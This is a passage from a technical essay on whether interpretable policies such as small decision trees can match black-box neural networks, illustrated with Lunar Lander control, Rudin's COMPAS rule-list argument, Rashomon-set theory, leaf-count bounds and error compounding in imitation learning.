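# Whether inherently interpretable models can match black-box performance in high-stakes control

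## What does it mean to compare an interpretable policy with a black box?

A model is inherently interpretable if its form lets a person follow how it computes its decisions. Researchers disagree about how much performance such models give up. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls it a myth that accuracy must fall as interpretability rises. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) reports that a decision tree with up to 1,024 end points scored 5,023 on a simulated running task, while the neural network it copied scored 8,898.

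These two positions do not directly contradict each other. Rudin drew mostly on predictions from tables of data, such as who will be rearrested after release from jail, whereas Ringer and Tokic's tree had to control a simulated body. Whether one kind of evidence bears on the other depends on exactly what each side compares. Explaining that requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward.

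### States, actions and returns

In *Lunar Lander*, a task from the widely used Gymnasium library of simulated test problems, a program must land a small spacecraft on a pad. Eight numbers, together called the *state*, describe the craft at each instant: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt, rate of spin, and one number for each of the two legs, which is 1 if the leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise.

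In the continuous version of the task, the *action* is two numbers between −1 and 1. One sets the main engine, which stays off for any negative value and runs from 50% to 100% of full throttle as the value rises from 0 to 1. The other sets the side boosters. The left one fires below −0.5, the right one fires above 0.5, and neither fires in between. According to the simulator's source code, *lunar_lander.py*, a new action takes effect fifty times per simulated second. Choosing real-valued actions many times in an episode is called *continuous control*.

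A *policy* is a rule that maps the current state to the next action. An *episode* is one attempt, from release at the top of the screen until the lander crashes, drifts out of view or comes to rest. The simulator gives a reward after every step. The reward rises as the lander gets closer to the pad, slower and more upright, and falls slightly for each frame of engine use. A crash subtracts 100 points and a safe landing adds 100. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and Gymnasium counts an episode as a solution if its return is at least 200.

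Training searches for a policy π that maximises the expected return, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number no greater than 1, gives later rewards less weight. Published comparisons commonly report the plain sum of rewards, with γ equal to 1.

In most current work the policy is a neural network. It computes many weighted sums of the eight inputs, passes each through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats the process on the results until it outputs two numbers. The largest network trained for the lander in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has 68,610 parameters, or adjustable numbers. Rudin uses the term *black box* for both functions too complicated for anyone to understand and functions that a company keeps secret. In control research the problem is nearly always complexity, since anyone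 can read all 68,610 parameters but doing so would not help much in understanding the policy.

### A tree with four leaves

A decision tree replaces the weighted sums with a sequence of yes-or-no tests. Each answer leads to another test or to a *leaf*, which gives the action. Here is a hand-written example for the lander, with three tests and four leaves. Positive tilt means the lander is leaning left.

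```
if tilt > 0.10:                        main −1.0, side +0.7
else if tilt < −0.10:                  main −1.0, side −0.7
else if vertical velocity < −0.30:     main +0.6, side  0.0
else:                                  main −1.0, side  0.0
```

Suppose the craft is directly above the pad at height 0.60, falling with a vertical velocity of −0.45 and tilting by 0.04. The tilt does not exceed 0.10, so the top test fails, and it is not below −0.10 either. The vertical velocity is below −0.30, so the computation ends at the leaf that sets the main engine to 0.6, which is 80% throttle, and leaves the side boosters off. A fiftieth of a second later, the tests run again from the top on the slightly changed state.

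This tree would be a poor controller. It doesn't test horizontal position, so it cannot steer towards the pad, and it doesn't test spin, so its corrections for tilt would tend to overshoot. A reader can find both faults without running the simulator, which is a fair part of what people want from an interpretable policy.

Each test above compares one state variable with a threshold, which makes the tree *axis-aligned*. The hand-written controller in *lunar_lander.py* combines variables instead. When the craft is directly above the pad with neither leg touching the ground, the controller fires the main engine if height plus vertical velocity is below −0.1. In the state just traced, the sum is 0.15 and the engine stays off, because there is still room to slow down. At height 0.20 and the same speed, the sum is −0.25 and the engine fires. A tree whose tests compare weighted sums of variables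 with a threshold is an *oblique* tree. On a plot of height against velocity, the boundary of this oblique test is a slanted line. An axis-aligned tree can have only horizontal and vertical boundaries, so it has to approximate the slanted line with a staircase, which takes extra leaves. The oblique tree needs fewer leaves, but its reader has to do more arithmetic at each test.

Trees also differ in what their leaves contain. The trees above have leaves with fixed actions, but many of those that Paleja and colleagues built have leaves with a formula that computes the action from the state.

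In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposed *simulatability* as a criterion, and much of the later work has adopted it. A model meets it if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He pointed out that following one decision of a tree takes less work than reading the whole tree, because a decision uses only one path from the top to a leaf. A tree with L leaves contains L − 1 tests, and a balanced one needs about log₂ L of them per decision. Growing a tree from 32 leaves to 1,024 therefore raises the number of tests in one decision from five to ten, while the number in the whole policy rises from 31 to 1,023. Lipton concluded that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

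Researchers usually respond by limiting size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, keeps its decision trees simulatable by capping their depth, and a cap of five levels would allow at most 32 leaves. That makes 32 leaves a reasonable working limit for a *small tree*, though people can still read slightly larger ones. It is also the largest size Paleja and colleagues used for their own trees.

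### Which model does the controlling?

Suppose someone has trained a large network to control the lander and wants people to be able to inspect the system. They could deploy the network alone and judge it by its landings.

Another option is to deploy the network with a *post-hoc explanation*, a separate model or summary that describes what the network does while the network still chooses the actions. For example, *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) builds readable trees that predict a network policy's future behaviour. Such a tree is judged by its fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the network. Rudin objects that a description with 90% agreement is wrong a tenth of the time. For a lander taking fifty actions a second, that would be about five wrong descriptions every second.

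The remaining choice is to let an interpretable policy fly the craft. No network then helps control it, and the person reads the same computation that fires the engines.

Trees made by *distillation* cause confusion here. In distillation, a simpler model, the student, learns to copy a trained network, the teacher, from the teacher's examples of states and actions. Ringer and Tokic made their trees this way. Much of the literature groups these trees with explanations. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists 17 works on distilled trees under "surrogate model" and 10 on directly learned trees under "inherently understandable". Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a converted tree is an approximation and "not the original policy".

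Those labels describe how a tree was produced, but for control it matters more whether the tree or the network chooses the actions. If the network still flies the lander, every disagreement between the two is an error in the explanation, and the warning from Milani and colleagues applies in full. A distilled tree that flies the lander itself is an interpretable policy, with the same standing as a tree trained without a teacher. Where it disagrees with the network, it is just taking a different action, which can be judged better or worse by the return.

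### High stakes and complexity

"High-stakes" refers to the harm an error can cause. Rudin uses the term for decisions that deeply affect human lives, such as bail, parole and medical care. This is separate from the task's complexity, which depends on how many variables matter, how they interact, and how finely and how often the policy must act.

A task's stakes can vary separately from how hard it is to learn. Predicting whether a person will be rearrested has grave consequences for that person, but Rudin presents a model for it with only three short rules about age, sex and prior offences. The simulated runner on which Ringer and Tokic's tree fell so far behind has 17 state variables and 6 actions, but nobody is hurt when it falls over. The lander task would become high-stakes if the same equations described a craft with people aboard, but it would be no harder to learn. Driving on public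 roads is both high-stakes and hard to learn.

Experiments on simulated bodies therefore test how well a policy handles complexity. Their results apply to a high-stakes application only to the extent that it is similar in difficulty. A good score on an easy task does not assure a good score on a hard one, even if both are dangerous.

### What a fair comparison has to fix

**The task and its performance measure.** Both sides need the same state variables to begin with. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree for balancing a pole that received an extra, engineered input expressing how urgent a correction was. With it the tree could approximate slanted boundaries at a depth of seven. The same trick would work on the lander: add "height plus vertical velocity" as a ninth variable, and the oblique test becomes an axis-aligned one. That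 is good engineering, but part of the credit belongs to whoever designed the variable. (Seven levels also allow up to 128 leaves, well beyond a small tree.)

Whether an interpretable policy matches a black box can depend on the measure used. On the continuous lander task, Ringer and Tokic's network averaged a return of about 262, and a 32-leaf tree pruned from its distilled copy averaged 206.4. The tree passed the *solved threshold*, the return of 200 at which the task counts as solved, but reached only 78% of the network's return. The tree's returns had a spread of ±91, so many single landings probably fell below 200, and the trees with 31 and 33 leaves averaged 168.2 and 194.1.

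The threshold for counting a task as solved is partly subjective. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, Ringer and Tokic set it at 1,500. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, and noted that they had adjusted some thresholds subjectively. Ringer and Tokic's unpruned tree scored 1,815, which meets their threshold but not the higher one. Their network scored 3,917. *Parity*, meaning a return statistically indistinguishable from that of the best neural network on the same task, is a much harder standard than either threshold.

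**The limit on model size**

On the lander, Paleja and colleagues trained networks of several sizes and a 32-leaf tree with a fixed action in each leaf.

| Policy for the lander | Parameters | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 32-leaf tree, fixed actions | 157 | 192.4 |
| Smallest network | 110 | 231.6 |
| Middle network | 222 | 288.7 |
| Largest network | 68,610 | 298.5 |

The tree trails the largest network by 106 points and the smallest by 39, though the 39-point gap is uncertain because the smallest network's result varied so much (±49.8). The comparison with the largest network measures how much performance a person gives up by insisting on a small tree, while the comparison with the smallest gives some evidence about how trees and networks differ as types of model. Reporting only one comparison therefore leaves the other question open.

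Which tree is larger also depends on how size is measured. An eight-leaf tree with a formula over all eight state variables in each leaf has 165 parameters, slightly more than the 32-leaf tree with fixed actions, though it has a quarter as many leaves. Ringer and Tokic, who count leaves, concede that a larger tree can be easier to read than a smaller one if its variables are clearer.

A comparison depends on how much effort went into training each model. Rudin questioned whether it is fair to compare CART, a tree-growing algorithm from 1984, with a deep learning model from 2018. In Paleja and colleagues' lander experiments, an ordinary decision tree with 256 leaves averaged −285.5. A 32-leaf tree averaged 184.7 after training with DAgger, in which the teacher also labels the states the student reaches. With the better training method, a tree with an eighth of the leaves scored about 470 points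 higher.

A comparison can also favour the tree because the black box was poorly trained. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports students that outperformed their teacher at switching connections in a power grid. It gives the teacher's incomplete training as one reason and adds that longer training might change the outcome. On the version of the lander with on-off engines, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 233 and its teacher 149. They suspect that the teacher was overfitted. Whatever the cause, the teacher missed the score at which the task counts as solved, so beating it is little evidence about black boxes in general.

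Distillation also doesn't show how well the best tree of a given size could perform. *SPOT* (2025), which proposes a method for optimising tree policies directly, cites earlier work in which training a tree on the task itself beat training it to imitate a network. A distilled tree's return is therefore a lower bound on the best return possible for a tree of its size, and a low return may be due to distillation rather than the limits of trees.

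A fair comparison accounts for luck in the same way for both kinds of policy, because two training runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different policies. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) averages each method over five training runs with five episodes each. Kohler and colleagues fitted roughly 40,000 student policies, kept the best of each class for each task, and tested those again on 100 new episodes. The new episodes remove the bias from selecting policies by a lucky score, but the student policies were still chosen from thousands of attempts, while the teacher policies came ready-made from a public collection.

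## Why hold that high-stakes decisions do not need black boxes?

Rudin argues against relying on black boxes with post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. Her premises are that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful to it, that unfaithful explanations are dangerous when errors have serious consequences, and that an interpretable model is usually just as accurate, so people rarely need to accept that danger.

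The conclusion depends most on the claim about accuracy. A hospital might reasonably accept imperfect explanations if black boxes made far fewer diagnostic errors, but it gains nothing by accepting them if an interpretable model makes no more errors than the black box.

### How explanations mislead

If an explanation reproduced everything a black box computes, it could replace the black box, and Rudin would say the original model was already interpretable. Any other explanation differs from the black box somewhere, and a person reading it usually can't tell where.

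An explanation that predicts a black box's outputs well may still misdescribe how the black box reaches them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model relied on race, and accused COMPAS of relying on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model can use race to approximate scores computed from age and criminal history alone. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations.

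A person who can't see inside a model also can't correct it sensibly. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves. She suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, they would see that the variable was missing.

These examples show that people should not treat an explanation as a full account of a black box, but explanations can still be useful. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which identified the type of X-ray machine. She grants that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem.

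### What Rudin claims about accuracy

Rudin's claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table listing age and number of prior arrests. With such data, she writes, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models and much simpler ones after good data preparation. Her complex models include neural networks and random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, while her simpler ones include short lists of rules and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

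She makes a weaker claim about images, where she accepts that deep learning greatly improves performance and argues only that some forms of interpretability can be added without losing accuracy. One of her examples is a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network was about as accurate as the black boxes it was derived from. A person can see which comparisons decided the answer but could not work through the whole calculation by hand, so the network would fail Lipton's test of simulatability.

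Rudin also acknowledges that some high-stakes application might require a complete black box. She says she had not yet encountered one, despite working on many applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and financial risk. She does not list robots or vehicles.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Her best-known evidence is the three-rule model of rearrest, which covers the two years after release:

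```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male:                predict arrest
else if age is 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences:    predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences:             predict arrest
else:                                           predict no arrest
```

An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced these rules from data on Broward County, Florida. It searches for the list that minimises

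(fraction of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.005, a longer list is justified only if each added rule cuts the training error by at least half a percentage point. Testing every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to discard large groups of lists at once. On the Broward County data, it took less than a minute to find a list and prove that no other list had a lower sum of training error and penalties.

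*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares the accuracy of rule lists learned by CORELS with that of COMPAS. Over ten splits of the data into training and test cases, the CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. The difference is negligible, given standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.9 percentage points.

This is good evidence that courts did not need a secret score to get this level of accuracy. It is much weaker evidence on whether complicated models can outperform simple ones, because COMPAS may not be complicated. Rudin notes that experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if it were public. She also cites other studies that are more relevant to complexity, which found that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted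 rearrest with about equal accuracy across many definitions and types of crime.

The number of inputs to COMPAS is also in dispute. Rudin puts it at more than 130. Equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, had already rejected a similar figure given in another article. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* states that the risk assessment "has six inputs only". According to the company, most of the others measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. Equivant has an interest in the answer, and its statement is hard to check because the model is secret. The number matters for Rudin's argument that long questionnaires invite typing errors. If 1% of entries contain an error, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will have at least one, but only about 6% of those with six entries.

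### Correcting the data in New York

Rudin's other main example comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. *A Process for Predicting Manhole Events in Manhattan* (Rudin et al., 2010) describes the part of the project that ranked manholes and service boxes by their risk of fires, explosions and smoke. The power company used the rankings to help decide which repairs to do first. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* extends the approach to feeders, cables, joints and transformers.

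The data were messy and included free-text trouble tickets, records from a new inspection programme, and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. Rudin reports that performance differed by at most 1% when the team ran different algorithms on a fixed version of the data. The researchers gained much more by reading their models, noticing what looked wrong, and correcting the data and their assumptions about it. The most accurate predictors they found were sparse models, which use only a few variables or rules.

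This example supports a broader claim than the one about COMPAS. Most published comparisons give every algorithm the same fixed data, so they leave out any improvement that comes from people understanding a model and correcting what went into it. In control, a reader could likewise add the missing spin test to the four-leaf lander tree. But Rudin's essay gives no figure for the improvement in New York, and no second team tried black boxes on the same data. The project also made predictions for people planning repairs and did not operate the grid itself.

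### Why there might be a simple model among the good ones

Rudin offers a mathematical reason to expect accurate interpretable models to exist in general, which a few examples can't show. If many different models perform about equally well on the data, at least one of them is likely to be simple. The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

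Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the argument precise. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the average error of model f on the training data, and f* the model in F with the lowest such error. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin θ of the best:

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }.

The *Rashomon ratio* is the fraction of all models in the class that belong to this set of good models.

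In one theorem by Semenova and colleagues, the simple class is a random sample from a complex class of 100,000 models. If 1% of the complex models are good, 526 simple models are enough to guarantee, with at least 99% probability, that the best of them has near-optimal accuracy. If only 0.1% are good, 5,156 are needed. Semenova and colleagues admit that the set-up is artificial, since nobody picks a simple class by drawing models at random. Decision trees with few leaves, for instance, might all be far from the good models.

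A more realistic theorem replaces the random sample with a requirement that the simple class approximate the complex one well. Suppose that every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. Suppose also that the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ, meaning some model and everything within δ of it. The model at the centre then has a simple model within δ, which lies in the ball and therefore in the Rashomon set, so it is also a good model. If the set contains several such balls that don't overlap, each contains a different simple model, so there are at least as many good simple models as balls.

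The theorem also requires a smooth loss, so that a small change in a model's outputs causes only a small change in its measured error. It assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A policy violates that last assumption because its actions determine which states come next.

The requirement of good approximation can be very hard for trees to meet. A tree with fixed outputs divides the input space into pieces and gives one answer in each. Semenova and colleagues cite a general bound under which the approximation error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of pieces and d is the number of input variables. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 2^d times as many pieces. That is 4 times as many for two variables, 256 times for the lander's eight, and 131,072 times for the 17 in Ringer and Tokic's simulated runner. The bound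 has to cover every function of a certain smoothness, and particular functions can be far easier to approximate. Still, it shows that a small tree with many inputs may not meet the requirement.

Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, so they suggest running several standard algorithms on the same data as an indirect check. If all perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. They also fitted trees of increasing depth or polynomials of increasing degree to 52 public data sets. Every time, the training error fell at first and then levelled off. Beyond that point, more complex classes only reduced the share of good models, so moderate complexity was enough for those data sets.

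Later work proposes noise as the cause. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports that on 19 data sets the share of good models was larger in simpler classes than in more complex ones. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that when outcomes are noisy, people have to use simpler classes, and a larger fraction of the models in those classes look about equally good. Predicting rearrest seems to fit this account, since both COMPAS and the CORELS lists are wrong about a third of the time. The argument gives less reason for optimism about simple models on tasks where the inputs largely determine the outcome.

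### How large is the gap on other prediction tasks?

Comparing models on many data sets can test the accuracy claim directly, and *XNNTab* (2025) gives results for seven. The scores below are macro F1, the average across classes of a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect model scores 1. The black-box column shows the best of a random forest, a boosted set of trees and a neural network. The data set names are the paper's abbreviations.

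| Data set | Best black box | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Gap to the better simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.028 |
| CH | 0.751 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.016 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.015 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.036 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.098 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.190 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.042 |

On five data sets, the better simple model comes within about 0.04 of the best black box, which is consistent with Rudin's claim that large differences are uncommon. On CO and GE, the black box is clearly better. The type of simple model also matters a lot. On CA, logistic regression scores 0.358 and a decision tree 0.932, so anyone who tried only logistic regression would greatly overestimate the performance lost by using an interpretable model.

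*XNNTab* proposes a neural network built to use features that people can name. The network scores 0.634 on GE, almost the same as the best black box, but trails by 0.064 on CO. Rudin has warned about this kind of result because researchers tend to put more effort into tuning their own method than the ones they compare it with. The network is also much harder to work through by hand than a small tree, so its success on GE does not show that small trees can match the best black box there.

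A *generalised additive model* fits a separate curve for each variable and adds up the results, which makes it easy to see what each variable contributes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes a systematic comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, centred on these models, as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off between interpretability and performance. An additive model also won a prize in a 2018 credit-scoring contest, although the organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two kinds of model in that contest.

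Additive models do badly when the effect of one variable depends on the values of several others. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that the models' interpretability then reduces performance, although they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small data sets. Decision trees can represent such interactions, but the same paper finds that they can't outperform neural networks when data sets are very large and features are poorly defined.

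Well-defined features usually take work. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, tested models on several tabular data sets and, like Rudin, questioned the "common myth" that complex models outperform linear ones. But they also say that interpretable models need more time-consuming feature engineering to become accurate enough. They therefore train a black box, use it to find better features, and train a simple model on those features. The final model is readable, but some of its accuracy comes from the black box.

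Black boxes have also improved since Rudin wrote. In 2021 she and several co-authors wrote that neural networks generally have no advantage on tabular data. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that newer networks are highly competitive on such data and sometimes better, but that the best performers are still limited to smaller data sets and do not lend themselves to truly interpretable modelling. The claim that black boxes bring no benefit on tabular data has therefore weakened, though the improvement depends on the data set.

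*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared interpretable and black-box models on two public policy decisions. One was to identify Portuguese students at risk of failing, so that schools could offer them help. The other was to estimate house prices in King County, Washington, so that tax assessors would know which homes to inspect. For each decision, the researchers trained two types of interpretable model and two types of black-box model. The interpretable and black-box models performed similarly on general measures such as overall accuracy.

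The black boxes had higher precision among the top 25% of cases, meaning the share of correct predictions in the quarter that a model ranks highest. This measure matters to a school that can help only some of its students. So two models can score the same on the usual measure but differ on the one that matters for the decision.

Bell and colleagues also asked people to predict the models' outputs and to name the most important variable in a decision. They found no statistically significant difference in how well people understood black boxes and interpretable models. Many participants who were shown a decision tree named the variable at the top, whether or not it mattered most. These results weaken the assumption that a readable model is enough for people to understand it. They do not refute Rudin's first premise because, as Bell and colleagues recognise, predicting what a model will do is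 different from checking how it does it.

### What Rudin and her co-authors say about control

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) see no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they say there is almost always one between accuracy and *sparsity*, particularly for extremely small models. Limiting a tree to 32 leaves is a sparsity constraint, so they would not expect such a tree to match a neural network on every task, and one that falls behind does not contradict their position.

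They think many decision trees perform worse than they need to. CART, the 1984 method, builds a tree from the top down and never goes back to fix a bad split. On a standard benchmark, CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that was right on 69.4% of new cases. GOSDT, a newer algorithm that searches for the best balance of accuracy and size, produced one with nine leaves that was right on 73.2%. A poor result from CART may therefore be weak evidence of what trees can do.

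According to Rudin and colleagues, exact methods of this kind could handle thousands of examples and tens of yes-or-no variables in about ten minutes. Continuous variables are much harder, because every possible threshold becomes another yes-or-no variable and the search grows enormously. This limit matters for control because a robot's state consists mostly of continuous variables, such as angles and speeds.

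Rudin and colleagues are at first confident about robots. They consider a familiar thought experiment in which a patient must choose between an accurate robotic surgeon that nobody understands and a less accurate human one. They answer that someone could build an interpretable robotic surgeon, and that there is "no reason to believe" it would be worse than a black box. Their evidence is that interpretable networks match black boxes on difficult image-recognition benchmarks. This is relevant to how well a surgical robot could recognise what it sees, but image recognition does not test how well the robot could decide how to move, which surgery also requires.

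They are much more cautious about reinforcement learning, the last of the paper's ten "grand challenges". They write that they know of no general, well-performing method for deep reinforcement learning that makes an agent's actions or intent transparent. They discuss one earlier attempt, in which Verma and colleagues wrote policies as short programs in a readable language. The programs performed slightly worse than the neural networks they were meant to explain.

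Rudin and colleagues give two possible reasons. The method approximated an existing network, as distillation does, and optimising the program directly might have worked better. Or there might be no sparse set of rules that performs well on the task. They don't know which reason is right, and they call for a simple test, similar to measuring a Rashomon set, that would show whether a good interpretable policy exists before anyone tries to develop an algorithm to find it.

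## Why might control demand more than prediction?

Rudin and colleagues offered two explanations, a poor method of copying and the lack of any small set of rules that works, and theoretical work bears on both. Some very simple control rules can only be represented by a decision tree with an enormous number of leaves, and errors in a copied policy can build up over an episode, unlike errors in separate predictions. However, Rudin and two co-authors have proved that one family of sequential tasks always has an optimal policy in the form of a tree of limited depth.

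### How many leaves does a simple rule need?

Controllers often act on sums, as the hand-written lander controller does when it adds height to vertical velocity. Suppose a teacher's action is

u = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d,

where each of the d state variables lies between −1 and 1. A student tree has a fixed action in each leaf and must stay within an error e of u in every state.

Each leaf of an axis-aligned tree covers a box. Call the lengths of its sides w₁, …, w_d. Between the lowest corner of the box and the highest, u rises by w₁ + … + w_d. One fixed action can be within e of both extremes only if that rise is at most 2e. Among boxes whose sides add up to 2e, the one with all sides equal to 2e/d has the largest volume, (2e/d)^d. The whole state space has volume 2^d, so the tree needs at least

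2^d ÷ (2e/d)^d = (d/e)^d leaves.

A regular grid of equal boxes achieves exactly this number whenever d/e is a whole number. An oblique tree does far better, because it can test the sum itself. Its leaves are slanted slices, each covering a stretch in which u changes by 2e, and d/e of them cover the full range from −d to d. With e set to 0.1, the counts are:

| State variables | Leaves, axis-aligned tree | Leaves, oblique tree | Coefficients in the formula |
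|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 400 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 2,560,000 | 40 | 4 |
| 8 | about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 80 | 8 |

Part of this growth comes from holding the error at 0.1 while the largest action grows with d. If the allowed error is instead a tenth of the largest action, the leaf count is 10^d, which is still 10,000 for four variables. This growth is exponential even though a plain sum is about as simple as a function of d variables can be. The general bound that Semenova and colleagues cite has the same exponential form.

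By the same formula, the worst error of a 32-leaf tree is at least d ÷ 32^(1/d). For two variables that is 0.35, on actions between −2 and 2. For eight variables, the number in the lander's state, it is 5.2, on actions between −8 and 8. A tree with a single leaf that always outputs 0 would have a worst error of 8, so adding 31 leaves reduces the worst error by at most about 35%.

Oblique tests lose much of their advantage when one tree controls several motors. Suppose a policy has six actions, as the simulated runner does, and each action copies a different state variable. Every leaf has to fix all six actions, so it can cover only a region where none of them varies by more than 0.2. The tree therefore needs a million leaves, whatever kind of test it uses. A separate tree for each action would need only ten leaves. Putting a formula in each leaf would also solve the problem, but the reader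 would have more arithmetic to do.

The same counts apply to predicting a number, such as a house price. But Rudin's main examples are yes-or-no predictions, where one leaf can cover a large region on one side of the decision boundary. Continuous control requires real numbers as outputs, usually several at a time.

### Does a controller need accurate actions?

A tree's leaf count limits how accurately it can copy actions, but not the return it can earn. A policy can earn a high return even when its actions are quite inaccurate.

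In a simple example, a teacher controls a cart whose position x should be 0. At each step it chooses u = −x, and the cart moves by a tenth of u. If each of a student's actions is wrong by at most 0.1, the cart's distance from the target after a step is at most 0.9 times the old distance plus 0.01. The cart therefore gets to within about 0.1 of the target and stays there however long the episode lasts, because the student chooses each action based on the current position, which includes the effects of earlier errors. A tree with ten leaves can achieve this accuracy for positions between −1 and 1.

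Two leaves are enough to bring x near the target and keep it there if the student doesn't have to copy the teacher. One such student outputs −1 when x is positive and +1 otherwise. Close to the target, its action differs from the teacher's by almost 1. Yet starting from x = 1, it comes within 0.1 of the target in nine steps, while the teacher takes 22, and then moves back and forth within that range.

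Engineers call a policy that uses only extreme actions *bang-bang control*. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain when it is optimal. They consider a state s that changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, where the action a lies between −1 and 1, and a reward of r(s) minus a cost c(a) for acting. At each instant the best action maximises

p·g(s)·a − c(a),

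where p measures how much a small change in the state is worth later on. If acting is free, this expression is a straight line in a, so its maximum lies at one end: +1 when p·g(s) is positive and −1 when it is negative. (When p·g(s) is exactly zero, the condition does not determine the action.) If the cost is |a|, much like a charge for fuel, the best action is generally −1, 0 or +1. If the cost is a², intermediate actions are generally better.

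To test this, Seyde and colleagues changed four learning algorithms so that the network could choose only the lowest or highest value of each action. They trained it on simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of benchmark tasks that includes a walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot. The restricted networks generally performed as well as networks that could use the whole range, which often settled on extreme actions anyway. In a further test, they trained restricted networks to copy unrestricted ones. The restricted networks did surprisingly well on every task except the one with a humanoid body.

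These results considerably weaken the geometric argument, since a tree that needs only a few distinct actions doesn't have to approximate a smooth function. But they don't show that a small tree would succeed, because the policies in these experiments were still neural networks that used the state to determine when to switch, and the boundary between −1 and +1 may be complicated. Six motors also allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of extreme actions, twice the number of leaves in a small tree, although a good policy might not use them all.

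Extreme actions cause more problems on real machines than in benchmarks. Seyde and colleagues warn that constant switching can damage hardware and that energy and maintenance costs matter on a real robot. Even in simulation, their restricted policy swung up and balanced a pole on a cart, but kept incurring a penalty for effort because it could not push gently.

The leaf count also applies only if the tree must be accurate in every possible state. A body that runs steadily repeats nearly the same cycle of states, which fills only a tiny part of the space. The tree needs small boxes only there and in the states from which the body has to recover after a stumble. If the teacher rarely stumbles, a tree trained to copy it will have few examples of recovery to learn from.

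### Why copied policies drift

In control, a wrong action changes the state the policy must act in next, while a wrong prediction about one defendant doesn't change the next defendant's record.

If a teacher policy always keeps a lander nearly upright, its flights contain few examples of a badly tilted craft. If a student decision tree trained on those flights fires the wrong booster, the craft may lean further than the teacher ever allowed. The tree still has a leaf that covers that state, but the leaf's action is based on examples from quite different situations. The action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and a second wrong action may tip the craft further.

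Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much this can cost in plain imitation, where the student learns only from the teacher's own episodes. Let ε be the probability that the student picks a different action from the teacher, averaged over the states that the teacher visits. Suppose an episode has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost, then

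J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The student makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, it never recovers and wastes the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying these two quantities and summing over all t gives the expected number of wasted steps, which is at most the smaller of T²ε and T.

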